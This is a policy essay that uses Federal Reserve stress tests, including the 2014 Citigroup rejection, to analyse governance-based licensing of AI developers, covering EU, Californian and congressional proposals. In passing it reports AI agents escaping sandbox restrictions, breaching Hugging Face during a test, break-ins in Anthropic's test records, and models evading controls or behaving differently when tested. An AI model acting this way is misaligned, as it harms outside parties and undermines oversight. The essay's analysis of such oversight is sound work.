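Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. It belongs to the shareholders, so it can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Supervisors compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A bank with $100 billion of capital and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If it loses $45 billion in a recession and pays its shareholders $10 billion, the ratio falls to 4.5%, compared with 5.5% if it pays them nothing. The Fed therefore concentrated on dividends and share buybacks, which both take capital out of a bank.

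The Federal Reserve ran its first stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis. The Fed examined the 19 largest banks and required ten to raise a total of $75 billion, according to *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Yearly tests began in 2011. The Fed's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) covers 30 banks and describes the following steps.

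1. The Fed wrote scenarios for a recession and a financial shock. Each bank also wrote its own, aimed at its particular weaknesses.
2. Each bank estimated its losses, income and capital under all the scenarios for the next nine quarters. It sent these estimates to the Fed with a capital plan, which listed the dividends and buybacks it intended to make.
3. The Fed put the bank's data through its own models and worked out how much capital would remain if the bank made every planned payment during the crisis.
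4. The bank saw the Fed's preliminary figures and had one chance to reduce its planned payments.
5. Examiners separately graded how the bank had produced its plan.
6. The Fed accepted or rejected the plan and published its decision.

To pass the numerical part of the test, a bank had to keep its main capital ratio above 5% in every quarter and meet several other minimums. Examiners graded the bank's process separately, using seven principles that covered risk management, estimates of losses, estimates of income, the combined effect on capital, capital policy, internal controls and governance. According to GAO, some examiners worked on a single bank and knew it well, while others compared one subject, such as loss estimates, across many banks. They rated the bank on each principle from 1 (strong) to 4 (unsatisfactory), and a committee of senior officials settled disagreements.

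A bank whose plan failed on either ground could not pay its shareholders anything without the Fed's written permission. In practice, the Fed had usually let such banks continue their existing payments but refused any increase.

### Citigroup and Zions in 2014

In March 2014 the Fed rejected five of the 30 plans, four of them on qualitative grounds. The ratios below are the lowest the Fed projected for each bank in its harshest scenario, and they include three banks with accepted plans for comparison.

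| Bank | Lowest projected ratio (minimum 5%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Rejected for weak governance, controls and estimates |
| Santander's US company | 7.9% | Rejected for widespread weaknesses, including governance and data systems |
| HSBC's US company | 6.6% | Rejected for weak governance, controls and estimates |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Rejected for weak estimates and scenarios |
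| Goldman Sachs | 6.1% (5.7% before it reduced its payments) | Accepted |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | Accepted |
| Bank of America | 5.3% (5.0% before it reduced its payments) | Accepted |
| Zions | 4.4% | Rejected on the numbers |

RBS Citizens failed despite having the fifth-highest ratio of all 30 banks. Citigroup also failed, although eight of the 25 banks that passed had lower ratios. Zions, by contrast, was short of capital even though the Federal Reserve found no critical weakness in how it planned. According to Zions Bancorporation (2014), its ratio would have fallen to 3.6% without the steps in its plan, which included issuing about $400 million of new stock.

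The Fed gave two reasons for rejecting Citigroup's plan. The bank could not project its income and losses well enough for important parts of its global business, and its own scenarios did not test the full range of its activities. Supervisors had already raised some of these problems, and Citigroup had not made enough progress on them. The Fed added that no single weakness would have justified an objection, but together they cast doubt on the "overall reliability" of the bank's planning. Citigroup had also just discovered a loan fraud at its Mexican subsidiary. Gandel (2014) reported in *Citi and four other banks stumble in Fed stress tests* that a Fed official said the fraud had nothing to do with the decision.

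The rejection was expensive for shareholders. Citigroup disclosed in *Citi Statement on 2014 CCAR Results* (2014) that it had asked to buy back $6.4 billion of shares by the end of March 2015 and to raise its quarterly dividend from one cent to five. The Fed held it to $1.2 billion of buybacks and the one-cent dividend. With about three billion shares outstanding, the refused payments came to roughly $5.7 billion. The money stayed in the bank, so shareholders had to wait for it but did not lose it outright. Citigroup's chief executive, Michael Corbat, said he was "deeply disappointed" and pointed out that the plan had passed the quantitative part of the test.

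By April, Citigroup had up to 2,000 employees working on stress testing, more than 500 of them for most of their time, according to American Banker's *Citi faces mounting tab to fix regulatory operational issues*. A senior executive, Eugene McQuade, postponed his retirement to lead the effort. The bank had not yet received formal notice of what was wrong with its plan. In June the Fed granted all four banks' requests for more time and moved the deadline for new plans to January 2015 (Federal Reserve, *Deadline extension for capital plan resubmissions*, 2014). In September the finance chief, John Gerspach, admitted that the bank had gone into the test with "a false set of understanding" of the Fed's requirements (Fox Business, *Citigroup Expenses Rise to Meet Stress Testing*).

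On 11 March 2015 the Fed accepted Citigroup's new plan, which included the five-cent dividend and up to $7.8 billion of buybacks. In *Letter to Shareholders*, Corbat credited better scenarios, better models and more involvement from all the bank's businesses. But a senior Fed official told reporters that approval meant "only" that supervisors saw nothing needing immediate attention, according to American Banker's *Citigroup Outflanks Peers in Fed's Stress Test*.

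Citigroup may have become more prudent or may have learned what the examiners wanted, and Gerspach's admission fits either explanation. Banks could buy some of what the examiners looked for. More than a third of the 19 firms that GAO interviewed used consultants, and one hired them for tasks that included documentation and technical writing. But several firms told GAO that the exercise had improved their ordinary business decisions, such as how they priced products, and they had little reason to flatter the programme while complaining about its cost. Not every bank could easily buy a pass, either. Santander failed on qualitative grounds again in 2015, as did Deutsche Bank's American trust company, while no bank failed on quantitative grounds that year (Federal Reserve (2015)).

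### What the examiners were grading

These decisions are good evidence for governance-based licensing. A regulator graded firms on their process, attached a penalty worth billions of dollars to a bad grade, and did not let a good test score cancel it. It also publicly reported the two kinds of failure separately, so shareholders could tell a bank that was short of capital from one that could not measure how much capital it needed.

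However, most of the evidence for the process grade came from the test. Three of the seven principles concerned how a bank calculated its losses under stress, the resources it would have, and the effect of both on its capital. Even the governance principle covered whether directors and senior managers had considered if the scenarios were harsh enough and had reviewed the limits of the estimates. An examiner could have learned from Citigroup's charters and organisation chart who was responsible for forecasting losses, but could not have discovered that the forecasts were poor for parts of its global business until the bank was made to produce them.

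The history of the exercise also supports this. Supervisors examined banks long before 2011, yet the financial crisis revealed that many large banks had serious gaps in their ability to measure their risks. Fed staff told GAO that these gaps included missing data on the banks' exposures. Ordinary examinations had either missed the gaps or failed to get them fixed.

The Fed's stress-test rule still gives some support to the case for a licence without evaluations. The Fed could object if a bank had left serious supervisory problems unresolved, including problems unrelated to capital planning. An examiner can check from dated letters whether a bank fixed what it had promised to fix. Citigroup's failure to act on earlier warnings was part of the reason the Fed objected. This is evidence of how the bank handled warnings, but the warnings came from supervisors and need not have involved a test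 result.

The test results also depended on the quality of a bank's internal processes, because the Fed's models used data supplied by the banks. A bank with bad records could get a misleadingly good ratio, so the Fed would have had less reason to trust the ratios if it had graded nothing else. When the Fed later proposed dropping the qualitative objection, one of the two commenters who wanted to keep it argued that it protected the integrity of the data.

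The bank reviews fit the least demanding version of the challenge to governance-based licensing, in which a firm has to prove that it tests competently and uses what it learns, but does not have to get a good result. Examiners still needed a good deal of technical knowledge to judge whether a bank met this standard. The Fed had specialist teams for different types of loss, such as losses on consumer loans and on trading, because a generalist cannot easily judge whether a forecast is believable.

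The yearly exercise also gave the Fed recent work to grade even when nothing had gone wrong, and drills might do the same for an AI examiner. Every bank had to imagine a severe crisis each year, even during steady growth, so it could not avoid being graded by choosing not to look for problems.

### Why the Fed gave up the qualitative objection

Banks complained about the qualitative grade from early on, mainly because they could not tell how the Fed reached it. GAO largely agreed. The Fed had not published its rating scale or the role of its teams, and it explained its objections only in general terms. In 2016, for instance, it said that one bank's risk measurement, stress testing and data systems were deficient, but not what was wrong with them. Nearly all the banks GAO asked said feedback was sometimes unclear or inconsistent between Fed teams. Most said expectations rose every year while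 the guidance was sometimes unclear or out of date.

The exercise was also expensive. Six banks gave GAO estimates of their yearly costs, ranging from a few million dollars to more than $90 million, and said the documentation needed for the qualitative grade was one reason.

GAO made 15 recommendations, including fuller disclosure, and the Fed generally agreed with them. None called for abolishing the grade. American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes* reports that bankers were disappointed, and quotes a consultant who called the recommendations "tweaks". The quantitative side of the tests was also opaque. Banks found the Fed's models hard to predict, and some told GAO that they held between $500 million and $15 billion of extra capital to be safe.

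Publishing the grading method in detail would also have had a drawback, since banks could have written their plans to match it. In 2013 the Fed tried a compromise by publishing examples of strong and weak practice while warning that copying the strong ones would not guarantee a pass. Several banks found the document helpful, but the Fed stopped updating this kind of guidance after 2014.

The Fed exempted smaller and simpler banks from the qualitative objection in 2017. In March 2019 it voted to phase out the objection for the rest, and Lael Brainard was the only one of five governors to vote against the change, according to regreport.info's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’ in 2019* (2019). A bank would no longer face the objection after four years in the exercise if it passed in the fourth. The Federal Reserve (2019) announced that only five of the 18 banks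 in that year's review could still fail on qualitative grounds. After 2020 the objection would apply only to a bank that had failed in its fourth year, until it passed.

In the final rule (Federal Register, 2019), the Fed explained that the objection was meant to make banks fix weaknesses the crisis had exposed, and that by 2018 most of them met or nearly met its expectations for planning. They also had much more capital. Supporters of the change had argued that a surprise public rejection could frighten markets, and that supervisors should deal with poor planning through their usual, mostly private, channels.

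The Fed therefore dropped the public veto but kept grading the process. Under a newer rating system, supervisors give each large bank one rating for capital planning and another for governance and controls, and stress test findings count toward the capital rating. A bank with poor planning can get a deficient rating and, if the problem is serious enough, face enforcement action. The Fed also kept the power to publicly order a bank to reduce its payments. The new arrangement is probably weaker than the old one, because a bank that failed the test used to have to stop its payments unless the Fed allowed them, whereas supervisors now have to decide to act. Outsiders also have less information, because they no longer get a yearly list of which banks failed for poor planning.

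In 2026 the numerical results still have automatic consequences. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) shows that each large bank must hold capital of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of at least 2.5% that depends partly on its stress test result. The very largest banks must hold more. The Fed tested 32 banks this year but froze their buffers until 2027 while it took comments on its models (Federal Reserve, *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test*, 2026).

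On 30 September the Fed voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍, reports that the dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would weaken both the test and the banks. It also reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would make the test more like the qualitative review.

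### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Fed could grade a bank's process separately from its result partly because it controlled the test. It gave every bank the same scenarios, so differences in their capital ratios came from the banks rather than the scenarios. AI developers mostly choose their own evaluations, and two reasonable tests can give conflicting results, as OpenAI's and the British government's did for GPT-6 Astra.

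The Fed also had its own model of each bank's losses. If a bank forecast much smaller losses than the Fed did, the examiners had a reason to look more closely at how the bank had produced its forecast. An AI examiner would often have only the developer's figures, or those of outsiders who had access to the AI model for a few days. An advanced AI model may also behave differently because someone is testing it, which a bank's loans do not.

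However, bank stress tests are less reliable than they look. The Fed used a single severe scenario to decide whether banks had enough capital, although many kinds of crisis are possible, and GAO found that the Fed had not studied how uncertain the combined output of its models was. A projected ratio of 4.4% was an estimate for a hypothetical recession, but the Fed could act on it because banks and supervisors had agreed on a unit of measurement, a minimum and a yearly timetable. An AI regulator could also settle on all three long before anyone had perfected the tests.

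The penalties also differ. The Fed blocked an increase in Citigroup's payments to shareholders for a year but did not threaten its permission to operate. The penalty was severe enough to get 2,000 people working on the problem, without interrupting service to any customer. The Fed described Citigroup's weaknesses as each tolerable alone. A regulator whose only penalty was to withdraw an AI developer's licence might hesitate to use it over a similar set of weaknesses.

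## What laws and licensing bills ask an examiner to look at

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States licenses AI developers based on their governance. But both have rules about how developers manage risk, and three bills in Congress would go further. The duties in these texts show what evidence would be available to an examiner.

### Duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on any company that trains a model with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations and offers it in the EU, unless regulators grant a waiver. A code of practice explains how to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies.

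Measure 8.3 in the chapter is about promoting a "healthy risk culture". It and the previous measure, on resources, set the following expectations for a company.

- Staff can discuss decisions about risk openly and challenge them.
- Staff have channels for reporting concerns.
- The people who manage risk have enough resources, some independence, and incentives to estimate risk correctly.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
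- The company does not retaliate "in any form" against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

An examiner could check much of this from budgets, contracts and organisation charts. Open challenge is harder to check, because a company can permit it without anyone trying it. The examiner would need to see examples of decisions that somebody disputed, and find out what happened to the decision and to the person who disputed it.

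The code also requires a good deal of testing, normally including tests by independent evaluators for each new frontier model. It recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days before release, but Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. A company may skip outside evaluators if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer", a relative standard much like the one OpenAI seems to have used in September.

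After a serious incident, the company must report to the European AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Its reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. An examiner could learn a lot about a company from a few such reports, although lawyers disagree about which events must be reported.

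California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously, and must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These updates are useful to an examiner because they show how long the company took to answer each concern.

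New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California allows 15 days for most incidents, but only 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the European and the Californian rules. The company promises not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. For each model it does accept, it promises to record its reasoning, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. These justifications could be excellent evidence of what a firm did with a test result, because staff write them before anyone knows how the release will turn out, and later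 events can prove them wrong.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An examiner cannot verify such a judgement by comparing a date with a deadline or a score with a limit, and would struggle to check it without the test results. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but an examiner would have to see the evaluations to know how much doubt there was.

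The document has no section on risk culture, although the EU code has a measure on it. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of its EU framework, so the full version may cover the subject. The document also shows that a policy can reveal little about practice. According to it, OpenAI runs its models in a sandbox "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. But in late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

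| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural evidence | Independent risk staff, reporting channels, whistleblower policy, security against outsiders and insiders | Published safety framework, cybersecurity practices, anonymous reporting channel | Incident response plan, board oversight, staff screening, access controls |
| Handling evidence | Incident reports with causes and corrections, absence of retaliation | Incident reports, monthly updates to staff who raise concerns, compliance with the published framework | Written reasons for accepting each model's risk |
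| Result evidence | Evaluations by the company and by outsiders | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Test performance measured against risk tiers |
| In force? | Yes, for signatories since August 2025, with enforcement planned from August 2026 | Yes | Company policy, which California can enforce |
| A licence? | No | No | No |

Each of the three measures contains all three types of evidence. In California, the types also depend on each other, because to prove that a developer broke a promise tied to a model's abilities, the state has to establish what the model could do.

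### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI that were still under consideration in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an examination of governance. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on AI that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, with duties that increase with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives'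 *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for private verification organisations to assess whether a very large developer's safety framework and its "governance policies and practices" are adequate. It would require a licence for these organisations but not for the developers they assess.

Trahan has since revised the bill, so details of the July text may have changed. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Without a standard that defines adequacy, an assessor would find it hard to rule that a firm's governance is inadequate. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add requirements for containing models, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. An inspector can check much of a company's containment before any testing,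 so this change would strengthen the structural side of the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The approval is for the model, not the developer, which makes it product approval in the terms Carpenter and Ezell used for drugs. The challenge to governance-based licensing does not apply here, since nobody claims that product approval works without tests.

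The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require a company to keep a certain level of human oversight over its research, or to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, argued that Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

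Besides collecting scores, evaluators who work inside a company would see who came to meetings about a bad result, how long a decision took and whether managers tried to argue the result away. The draft would probably produce better evidence of how a company handles results than any of the other proposals, even though its main purpose is to test models.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August, is more explicit about how the types of evidence fit together. Under this plan, the government would examine whether each developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework is adequate. One federal team would test the models, and another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's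 permanent supervision of the largest banks, would examine the developer's practices.

The blueprint's reason for having both teams is that each would catch failures the other might miss. Tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing about it, while an examination of the company can show that the developer never ran the tests. This is an argument against licensing on either governance or test results alone.

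Two other provisions address problems from the cases of 2026. The minimum standards could never fall below the safety level of the previous cycle, so a developer could not weaken a promise below that level for any reason. And if people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer would have to halt until they resolve the dispute. An examiner could then check that the company stopped, without deciding which side was right about the model. But anyone able to start a formal dispute could delay a launch, so the rule would need to limit who can start one.

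| Type of evidence | Where the proposals would use it |
|---|---|
| Structural | FRONTIER: safety framework and governance policies (July text). SAFE: safety frameworks and required human oversight. ARI's blueprint: a named officer responsible for the framework, and a framework that meets federal standards |
| Handling | FRONTIER and SAFE: incident reports. ARI's blueprint: incident reports, and whether the developer acted when a model crossed a threshold |
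| Result | FRONTIER and MONITOR: testing with the help of private verifiers. SAFE: tests by government evaluators inside the company. ARI's blueprint: tests by a federal team |

### Control without a law

The federal government has been controlling some releases since June 2026 without any of these bills. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran from 12 to 30 June. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation was describing the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this practice into law.

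Little is known about the criteria officials use. In the June case, the government acted after learning that researchers had got past Fable 5's filters, which is evidence from results, but one case does not establish a rule. Officials may also consider how much they trust the company, as drug regulators seem to do. A developer that waits longer than a rival cannot tell whether its model or its management caused the delay.

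The arrangement has since become more formal, at least on paper. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a page on a news aggregator, reports that on 9 October the administration made it compulsory for AI companies to report security incidents but did not specify penalties. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four goals of a separate, non-binding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

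So the companies have four weeks to hire auditors, who will start work before the standards are ready. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, but an examiner would learn little from the fact that it had signed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, warned in June that the framework's evaluations and outside audits depended on methods that "do not yet exist". Short deadlines may still be useful if they get auditors working inside companies, since the methods are unlikely to develop without some practice.

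### Incidents that happen during a test

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would give the government an emergency power but leave out the kind of event that mattered most in 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would apply to companies that generate at least $500 million a year and require them to report serious safety incidents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a covered incident. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, covered incidents include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

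The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A repeat of the Hugging Face breach would probably not count, because the breach happened while OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its role, although Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the admission. The drafters may not have imagined a test that hurt outsiders.

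The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately. If they had to report every instance, they would overwhelm the department with reports and might test less. But an examiner who relied on reports under this definition would miss the Hugging Face breach and the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its own test records. The 2026 files on both companies might contain neither episode, and the examiner could not compare how fast each company stopped its tests or told its victims.

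SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. A developer must report a model that deceptively gets around its controls, except in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. A hacking test is designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, so a developer might still have to report agents that secretly evaded controls during one. Congress could instead exclude behaviour inside the test environment but count anything that reaches someone else's system.

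Even that rule would not cover the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had found agents moving through a network but knew of no outside victim. An examiner would need the company's own alert log to review such warnings. Another House bill, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would make developers report dangerous capabilities, so the government would not have to wait for an incident. The government would learn what the model could do, but not necessarily what the staff did about it.

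### A developer with no record

All these rules are easiest to apply to a company with a history. SB 53's full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new laboratory with billions from investors and no sales would have to report incidents to California if it trained a large enough model, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. ARI's blueprint would cover the laboratory sooner, once it had started training a model with 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year.

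Suppose such a company applies for a governance licence before it trains its first frontier model. Its policies are excellent, partly because it has hired people who wrote similar ones elsewhere. It has never had a worrying evaluation result, so nobody knows how its managers would respond to one. The regulator could refuse every such applicant, but then only existing developers could ever hold a licence. The regulator has at least three ways to learn more.

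The regulator could grant a provisional licence, which would allow limited work for a limited time, and review the company's record afterwards. Norway's rail regulator did something similar with its three-year authorisation. But the period may end with nothing to review. If each company has a one-in-five chance of a worrying result each year, 64 of 100 new companies will have had none after two years, and 33 will still have had none after five. It would be better to hold the full review after the first worrying result, whenever that comes, and to require a minimum programme of tests so that the company cannot postpone the review by not looking for one. At the pace of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had several such results within months, the wait might be short.

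The regulator would also have to decide which work is safe to allow in the meantime. Limiting the company to internal use would not be enough, because the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A provisional licence would therefore need an inspection of the company's containment before the first large training run.

The regulator could run a drill with an invented test result, similar to the false security alert suggested earlier.

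1. The regulator writes a false evaluation report on a model the company is training. The result is bad enough that the company's own framework requires it to stop or delay.
2. One or two senior people at the company know about the drill, keep it secret and can end it.
3. The report arrives through a normal channel, such as an outside testing firm.
4. Examiners record who reads it, who decides, how long the decision takes and whether work continues in the meantime.
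5. The regulator reveals the truth before the company misses a launch date or misinforms its investors.

Outsiders could not grade OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra because they did not know how bad the scores were. A drill would avoid this problem because the examiner chooses the scores. The examiner can also give every applicant the same bad results, much as the Federal Reserve gave every bank the same hypothetical recession.

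The drill's obvious weakness is that staff may see through it. Careful staff would probably rerun the test and soon find that they could not reproduce the result, so the examiner would have to grade the response in the first hours, especially whether the company paused the work while it checked. A company might also recognise the drill from its style or timing and behave better than usual.

In the earlier invented example, 60 of 100 careful firms and 15 of 100 careless ones delayed, so a delay meant an 80% chance that a firm was careful. Now suppose that 40 firms in each group recognise the drill and all of them delay. The remaining 60 in each group delay at the same rates as before, which adds 36 careful firms and nine careless ones. In total, 76 careful and 49 careless firms delay, so a delay now means only a 61% chance that a firm is careful.

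Failing the drill is as informative as it would be if nobody had recognised it. Only firms that believed the result fail. Of the firms that fail, 24 are careful and 51 are careless, so a failing firm has a 32% chance of being careful. Drills are therefore better for identifying firms to refuse than firms to approve. That 32% chance still makes one failure weak grounds for refusal, but it would fall to about 18% if a firm failed two independent drills.

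If drills are frequent, an engineer may suspect that a real result is another drill and react less urgently to it. The regulator could reduce this risk by running drills rarely or by announcing them to staff. An announced drill would still show whether people know who can stop a training run, but it would show much less about whether they would be willing to stop one.

Auditors reviewing a new company's past decisions would find that most of the logs and decision records Brundage and colleagues want them to read are nearly empty. They could still look at how the company handled smaller models, whether it delayed work to improve security, and whether it gave its safety staff the computing time it had promised. These decisions are real, which is an advantage over a drill, but most would have required little sacrifice from the company.

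An examiner could also look at the people who run a laboratory. The founders of a new laboratory have often held senior jobs at an older one, where they approved releases or objected to them. A fit-and-proper test would normally consider this history, but the records belong to the former employer, which is now a competitor and may not want to share them or give a fair account. A person's vote on a release is also hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluations had found. A single regulator supervising the whole industry would gradually build up its own files on these people, which would make their histories easier to assess.

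Auditors are also in short supply. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that there is no healthy market for independent verification and proposes that the government do all the examining at first. The audits that Brundage and colleagues consider feasible today could not rule out serious deception by a new company.

For a new developer, the most useful combination would probably be a drill and an inspection of its containment before training, followed by a provisional licence that ends in a review of its first real evaluation result. The audit would be more useful later, when the developer has made more decisions to examine.

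### Grounds for refusing a licence

The regulator could reject some applicants without relying on any evaluation evidence, but the grounds differ between designs. The governance licence in the table is hypothetical, since no current bill contains it.

| Design | Could it refuse without evaluation evidence? | Possible grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Governance licence with structural conditions | Yes | Nobody has authority to stop a model, security is weak, contracts silence staff, or the application contains false statements |
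| Drill | Yes, because the result is invented | Managers carry on despite a result that their own framework says should stop them |
| Provisional licence | Yes at the start, but usually not at the final review | At the start, weak containment or no credible testing plan. At the review, a poor response to a real result |
| Audit of past decisions | Sometimes | Missing records, punishment of objectors, or promised tests that nobody ran |
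| Approval of each model, as in the MONITOR Act | No, if approval depends on how safe the model is | The model is too dangerous, or its developer has not shown that it is safe |

A license refusal would be easiest to defend in court if it were based on a structural defect, such as nobody at the company being able to stop a training run. Whether such a defect exists is a yes-or-no question, and the company can fix it and apply again. A refusal based on a drill would be harder to defend, because the applicant could object that the incident it mishandled wasn't real.

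The decision also depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that an applicant is unfit, a new company with tidy documents and a good performance in a drill will get its licence, even though the regulator still knows little about its culture. If the applicant has to show that it is fit, the regulator can refuse a licence because the company has no record, without needing any evaluation evidence. But a company can hardly build a record of handling dangerous models until it is allowed to develop them.
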